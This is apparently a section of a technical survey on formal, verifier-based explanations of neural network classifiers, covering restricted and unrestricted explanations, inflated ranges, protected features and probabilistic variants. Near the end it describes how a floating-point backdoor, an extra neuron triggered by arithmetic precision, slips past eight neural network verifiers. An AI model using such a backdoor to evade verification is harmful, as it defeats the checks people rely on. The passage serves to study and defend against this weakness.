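The "no" in the fifth row comes from the classifier by Izza and colleagues for which $\{2\}$ is an explanation at $\ell_1$ radius 1 but not at 1.5. All inputs of the other class lie within distance 1.5 of the explained input, so $\{1, 3\}$, the only explanation at that radius, is also the only unrestricted one. A restricted explanation can therefore consist of a feature that no unrestricted explanation contains, so it is not always a shortened version of an unrestricted one.

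### No tolerance on the fixed features

Both definitions hold the fixed features at exactly their input values. At a radius of 5%, VeriX's explanations for handwritten digits fix about 180 of 784 pixels on average. The proof covers every change of up to 5% in the other 604 or so, but if one fixed pixel changes by a single step on the 8-bit brightness scale, the image is outside the certified region.

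Random noise almost never leaves every fixed feature at its exact value. Suppose noise gives every pixel a random 8-bit value within 5% of its original one. Each pixel then has at least 13 possible values, so the chance that all 180 fixed pixels keep theirs is below 1 in $10^{200}$. La Malfa and colleagues note that if the alterations follow a continuous distribution, the probability that a random altered text matches the fixed words exactly is zero, unless the explanation is empty. Requiring an exact value is natural for a word or a yes/no answer, but not for a brightness or a temperature.

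The exact condition also doesn't show how far the fixed feature can move before the class can change. In the three-feature classifier, the explanation is $\{1\}$ at both radius 1 and radius 0.6. At radius 1, the point $(0.999, 2, 2)$ is inside the ball and gets class 0, so even the slightest drop in the fixed feature can change the class. At radius 0.6, the two free features add up to at most 3.2, and the class stays 1 as long as $x_1$ is at least 0.8.

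A neural network's outputs vary continuously with its inputs. So if the verifier proves that the predicted class keeps a positive lead throughout a closed ball, the fixed features can also move by some small amount without changing the class, though the proof doesn't give that amount.

### Giving the fixed features ranges

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, replace each exact value with a set of values. An *inflated explanation* assigns to every feature $j$ of an abductive explanation $X$ a set $\mathbb{E}_j$ that contains $v_j$, such that

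$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}:\quad \Big(\bigwedge_{j \in X} x_j \in \mathbb{E}_j\Big) \;\rightarrow\; \kappa(x) = c.$$

Each $\mathbb{E}_j$ must also be maximal, so that adding any further value would break the guarantee.

Their example is a formula for student grades. The final score is either the mark for an optional research project or a weighted sum (30% quiz, 60% exam, 10% homework), whichever is larger. A score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with 5 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project has a final score of 8, which is a B. One abductive explanation is "quiz = 5 and project = 8". With those two marks fixed, the weighted sum can reach at most 8.5 and the project keeps the final score from falling below 8, so the grade is a B whatever the exam and homework marks are.

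The inflated version is "quiz between 0 and 6.6, and project between 7 and 8.8". The true upper limits are just under $6\tfrac{2}{3}$ for quiz and just under 9 for project. Izza and colleagues' figures are slightly lower, presumably because they widen numerical ranges in steps.

For a categorical feature, the algorithm adds one value at a time and keeps it if the guarantee still holds. In another published example, a classifier predicts accident risk from a driver's age group and car colour. For a young driver with a red car, the inflated explanation allows young or senior drivers and red, blue or green cars. The classifier's published rules give black cars the same prediction, so the maximal set of colours should also include black.

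Ranges also help when the unrestricted explanation is the entire input. In the three-feature classifier, widening feature 1 first gives

$$0.5 \le x_1 < 2, \qquad x_2 \le 1, \qquad x_3 \le 1.$$

This explanation covers infinitely many points, while the original covered only one. The result depends on the order in which features are handled. If feature 2 goes first, it can rise to 3, but $x_1$ then cannot fall below 1.

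Widening a range in small steps takes many queries. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) instead solves an optimisation problem for each end of the range. The solution is the nearest value at which the prediction can change, and the range stops just short of it. For the student's quiz mark, that value is $6\tfrac{2}{3}$.

The same idea works inside a ball. At $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.6, the three-feature explanation $\{1\}$ becomes "$x_1$ between 0.8 and 1.6", and at radius 1 it becomes "$x_1$ at least 1 and below 2". For images, the simplest version would give all fixed pixels the same tolerance $\tau$, smaller than $\epsilon$. Each query would bound the fixed pixels by $\tau$ and the free ones by $\epsilon$, and bisection would find the largest $\tau$ the verifier can prove. Unlike a standard VeriX explanation, the result would cover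 a slight dimming of the whole picture.

### What an empty explanation means

When the ball contains no adversarial example, Wu and colleagues write that there is no valid explanation, whereas Izza and colleagues count the empty set as a proper one.

They disagree only about what to call an empty explanation. With no features fixed, the restricted definition is the same as the definition of local robustness at $v$. An empty explanation is therefore the strongest certificate the restricted definition can give at a chosen radius, because it lets every feature move and so covers the entire ball. Wu and colleagues' reading suits someone who wants to see which pixels matter, since an empty set picks out none, but "no valid explanation" is a misleading label when robustness has been proved.

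An empty explanation certifies that no change within the radius alters the class, but features may still matter beyond that radius. For example, the three-feature classifier has an empty explanation at $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.3, although each feature can change the class alone if it moves far enough. An empty explanation therefore has to be reported with its radius.

### Features that cannot move inside the ball

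A feature with only the values 0 and 1 cannot change when the $\ell_\infty$ radius is below 1, because its other value is at distance 1. Freeing it therefore has the same effect as fixing it, so the deletion algorithm drops it from the explanation without ever testing its other value.

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) make the same point about robustness in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*. With categorical features and the $\ell_0$ distance, a radius below 1 rules out adversarial examples for every classifier. If a numerical feature is divided into steps, the radius must be at least one step.

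The effect is serious when the feature is protected. Suppose a classifier approves a loan if the applicant's income, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 0.5 and their sex is coded 0. It refuses everyone coded 1. One applicant has an income of 0.8 and is coded 0.

| Permitted region ($\ell_\infty$) | What can change the decision | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| radius 0.1 | nothing | empty |
| radius 0.4 | income | {income} |
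| unrestricted | income, or sex | {income, sex} |

The classifier refuses half the population because of their sex, but at radius 0.4 the explanation lists income and leaves out sex. The decision also passes La Malfa and colleagues' bias test, which frees only the protected features, at both radii, but fails it without the distance restriction.

Other encodings have the same problem. Many networks represent a category with one 0/1 input per option, exactly one of which is 1. Switching options changes two inputs by 1 each, a distance of 1 under $\ell_\infty$, about 1.41 under $\ell_2$ and 2 under $\ell_1$. Many verifiers also treat every input as a continuous range. At radius 0.4, they would test the value 0.4 for sex, which no applicant has, but not the value 1.

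Wu and colleagues suggest using VeriX to find bias in a skin-disease classifier. If the explanation included skin tone, a dermatologist could see that the diagnosis depends on it. If skin tone is a separate categorical input, a 5% ball never changes it, so its absence would prove nothing. If skin tone is visible only in the pixels, a 5% change in brightness is unlikely to turn one skin tone into a very different one.

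The remedy is to let protected features take any value in their domain and restrict only the others. This requires no new theory, because neither the deletion algorithm nor the duality depends on the shape of the region. In the loan example, letting income move by at most 0.1 and sex take any value gives the explanation {sex}.

### Objections to the unrestricted guarantee

Photographs show most clearly why Wu and colleagues object to unbounded changes. An unrestricted query about a photograph includes images of pure static. If the class changes on even one such image, a pixel stays in the explanation, which can grow to include the entire input.

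Constraints can exclude impossible inputs without a radius. Izza and colleagues allow a condition $\mathcal{C}(x)$ that every counterexample must satisfy. For personal records, it could rule out a five-year-old with a driving licence. Such conditions answer much of the objection about impossible inputs for tabular data, where people can write the rules down. They help little with images, because nobody has a formula for whether an image looks like a photograph.

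Unrealistic inputs also occur in practice. A faulty sensor can output zeros, and an attacker can submit anything. A proof that covers such inputs is useful for a system that has to cope with them, even if they are rare.

### Objections to the restricted guarantee

The user chooses the radius, and distance between pixel values is a poor measure of meaningful change. Tilting a handwritten digit by a few degrees moves the image outside a 5% ball, while a pattern of 5% noise that no camera would produce can force a pixel into the explanation.

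The restricted explanation also lacks global validity. An unrestricted explanation applies to every applicant who shares the fixed values, but a restricted one applies only to those who are also within the chosen distance of the original applicant.

Izza and Marques-Silva make a broader attack on local robustness. They prove that no classifier with real-valued features and at least two classes is robust at every point, whatever the radius:

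1. Take two inputs $a$ and $b$ that get different classes, and draw the straight line between them.
2. Somewhere on the line the class changes, so some point $z$ has inputs of different classes arbitrarily close to it.
3. Any ball around $z$ therefore contains an adversarial example.

Their example is a classifier with one feature that predicts class 1 when the feature is at least about 0.6946. The training input 0.7 is robust at every radius below 0.0054, but an input at the threshold is not robust at any positive radius.

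They conclude that the usual practice of checking robustness around sampled inputs, as in VNN-COMP, is misguided, and that any classifier declared locally robust is certainly not locally robust. The theorem is correct, but this conclusion follows only if "locally robust" means robust at every point. A counterexample at 0.6946 does not refute a proof of robustness at the input 0.7.

They also answer the objection that robustness should only matter for inputs that are likely to occur. They reply that any estimate of the input distribution is based on a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and that an unlikely input is still possible. Another proposal, which they take from earlier work, is to let the classifier abstain near a boundary. This changes how the classifier is trained, so it does not help to judge one that already exists.

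The theorem limits how far distance-restricted explanations generalise. However many inputs one explains, each explanation covers only the ball around its own input, and there are always inputs so close to a decision boundary that the smallest change can alter the prediction. Izza and Marques-Silva still recommend robustness tools as components for computing explanations, including restricted ones. This is consistent with the theorem, since a restricted explanation concerns one input, but such an explanation still has the limitation they criticise, because it cannot certify the classifier as a whole.

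### Relaxing certainty instead of range

Probabilistic explanations keep the whole feature space and accept some exceptions. Marques-Silva writes sufficiency as a probability,

$$\Pr\big(\kappa(x) = c \;\big|\; x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in X\big) = 1,$$

where every combination of values for the free features is equally likely. For features with finitely many values, this is the ordinary unrestricted definition. A probabilistic explanation replaces the 1 with a lower threshold, such as 0.95.

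In the admission example, eight possible applicants have good grades, and the classifier admits five of them, so the probability of admission given good grades alone is 0.625. Good grades would therefore be enough at a threshold of 0.6, but not at 0.95.

Wu and colleagues call probabilistic guarantees compromised, but distance-restricted guarantees are compromised too. A probabilistic guarantee allows a limited share of exceptions, which can be right next to the input, while a restricted one allows any number of exceptions outside its radius. Suppose a classifier has one feature between 0 and 1 and predicts class 1 from 0.04 upwards. For the input 0.05, the empty set passes at a threshold of 0.95 because 96% of all inputs get class 1, although lowering the feature by 0.011 changes the class. A restricted explanation with radius 0.02 has to fix the feature. With radius 0.005, the explanation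 is empty and guarantees nothing about inputs more than 0.005 away.

The threshold also depends on an assumed distribution, as the restricted guarantee depends on a chosen radius. A high probability under that distribution offers little protection if an adversary picks the inputs, but a proof over a ball still holds for every input in the ball that keeps the fixed features unchanged.

Lowering the threshold below 1 also invalidates the proof that the deletion algorithm returns a minimal set. The proof relies on the fact that a certainly sufficient set stays sufficient when more features are fixed, but a probability can fall when a feature is fixed. Suppose a classifier with two yes/no features outputs class 1 for every input except $(1, 0)$, and the input being explained is $(1, 1)$. The probability of class 1 is 0.75 with no features fixed and 0.5 with feature 1 fixed. At a threshold of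 0.7, the empty set passes and the larger set $\{1\}$ fails.

### Correct predictions and causes

Neither guarantee shows that the prediction is correct. Wu and colleagues state that VeriX explains the network's prediction whether or not it matches the true class. If the network classifies a "7" as a "1", the proof shows that it still classifies the image as a "1" under every permitted change to the free pixels.

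Neither guarantee identifies what caused the decision in the everyday sense. One of the admitted applicant's explanations leaves out grades, and another leaves out work experience. Each gives a set of values that is enough for the decision, and which one an algorithm returns depends on the traversal order. The applicant would also still be admitted if any single answer changed, so no single answer was necessary for admission. Contrastive explanations come closer to the everyday sense of cause because they show which changes could reverse the decision, but they too describe the classifier and not the world that its data came from.

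### The verified network and the deployed one

Verifiers normally prove results about a network that computes with real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers and rounds after each operation, so its output depends on the precision and the order of operations. For example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, computed from left to right, gives 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, where $2^{24} + 1$ rounds to $2^{24}$.

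Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this difference to build a backdoor. They give a digit classifier an extra neuron that computes such a sum, and the neuron's output determines whether the network behaves normally. One resulting network is 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11% in 32-bit.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 MNIST test images. Every configuration missed a backdoor triggered by precision and the hardest of three backdoors triggered by the order of additions, although the latter did not activate in any of the eight software and hardware environments they tried. The verifiers included MN-BaB, which SwiftXplain uses, and DeepPoly, which VeriX used for its bounds-only explanations. They did not test Marabou, but their argument applies to any verifier that analyzes only the real-number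 network.

On a backdoored network, even the trivial explanation that fixes the whole input is false, because the deployed network can classify the original input differently.

The danger seems much smaller for networks that nobody has tampered with. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines a certifier that bounds how quickly a network's scores can change. The certifier accepts an input if the predicted class's lead is larger than any change the bound allows within the radius. It has a formal correctness proof and computes without rounding, but it assumes that the network also computes without rounding.

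Murray found false certificates for all three of the image networks he tested, but only at radii between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. At the usual radii, a search around certified test images found none. That does not rule them out, but the rounding errors are tiny compared with the predicted class's lead on most images.

Adding a constant of one million to each neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, and subtracting its effect in the next layer, changes almost nothing in real arithmetic but causes large rounding errors in floating point. After this change, accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of the approved images, the search found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. There were 204 such images for a network that classifies clothing and 370 for one trained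 on CIFAR-10.

Explanations may be more vulnerable to rounding errors than these certificates are. The certifier in Murray's experiments overestimates how fast the scores can change, which leaves a margin that can absorb some rounding, but a complete verifier leaves no such margin. The deletion algorithm also frees features until it can free no more, which tends to leave the predicted class with little or no lead. In the three-feature classifier at radius 1, the certified square includes $(1, 2, 2)$, where $4x_1$ and $x_2 + x_3$ are equal, so any rounding in the wrong direction changes the class.

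One safeguard is to require a lead of at least $\gamma > 0$ in every query, where $\gamma$ is large enough to cover the rounding errors. This needs a proven bound on those errors for every input in the ball. Murray derives one for fully connected networks and checks the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the separate Python program that applies it has no formal proof. His certifier tests whole balls with every feature free, so on its own it can certify only empty explanations.

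Szász and colleagues expect verifiers to need strong assumptions about the environment in which the network runs, such as a known precision and a fixed order of operations. An explanation meant for a deployed system should therefore state these assumptions along with the radius.

### Checking the verifier's proofs

The verifier may also contain a bug. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that verifiers are too complex for anyone to prove their code correct, so users have to trust the proof checker, a much simpler program that checks the verifier's proofs. Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could also make rounding errors.

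*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a later checker, the first for neural network verification that has been proven correct. It still has to be extended to other verifiers. Proof size is another obstacle, because a verifier stores many intermediate results during its search in case the proof needs them. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a method that removes the results the final proof does not use.

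The deletion algorithm may run 784 queries to explain one image, but only the proof from the last successful query needs checking, because that query frees all the free pixels together. Minimality rests on counterexamples, which anyone can test on the deployed network. Sufficiency can't be tested this way, and a checked proof of it applies only to the network computed in exact real arithmetic. Checking the proof therefore removes doubts about the verifier's code but not about rounding in deployment.
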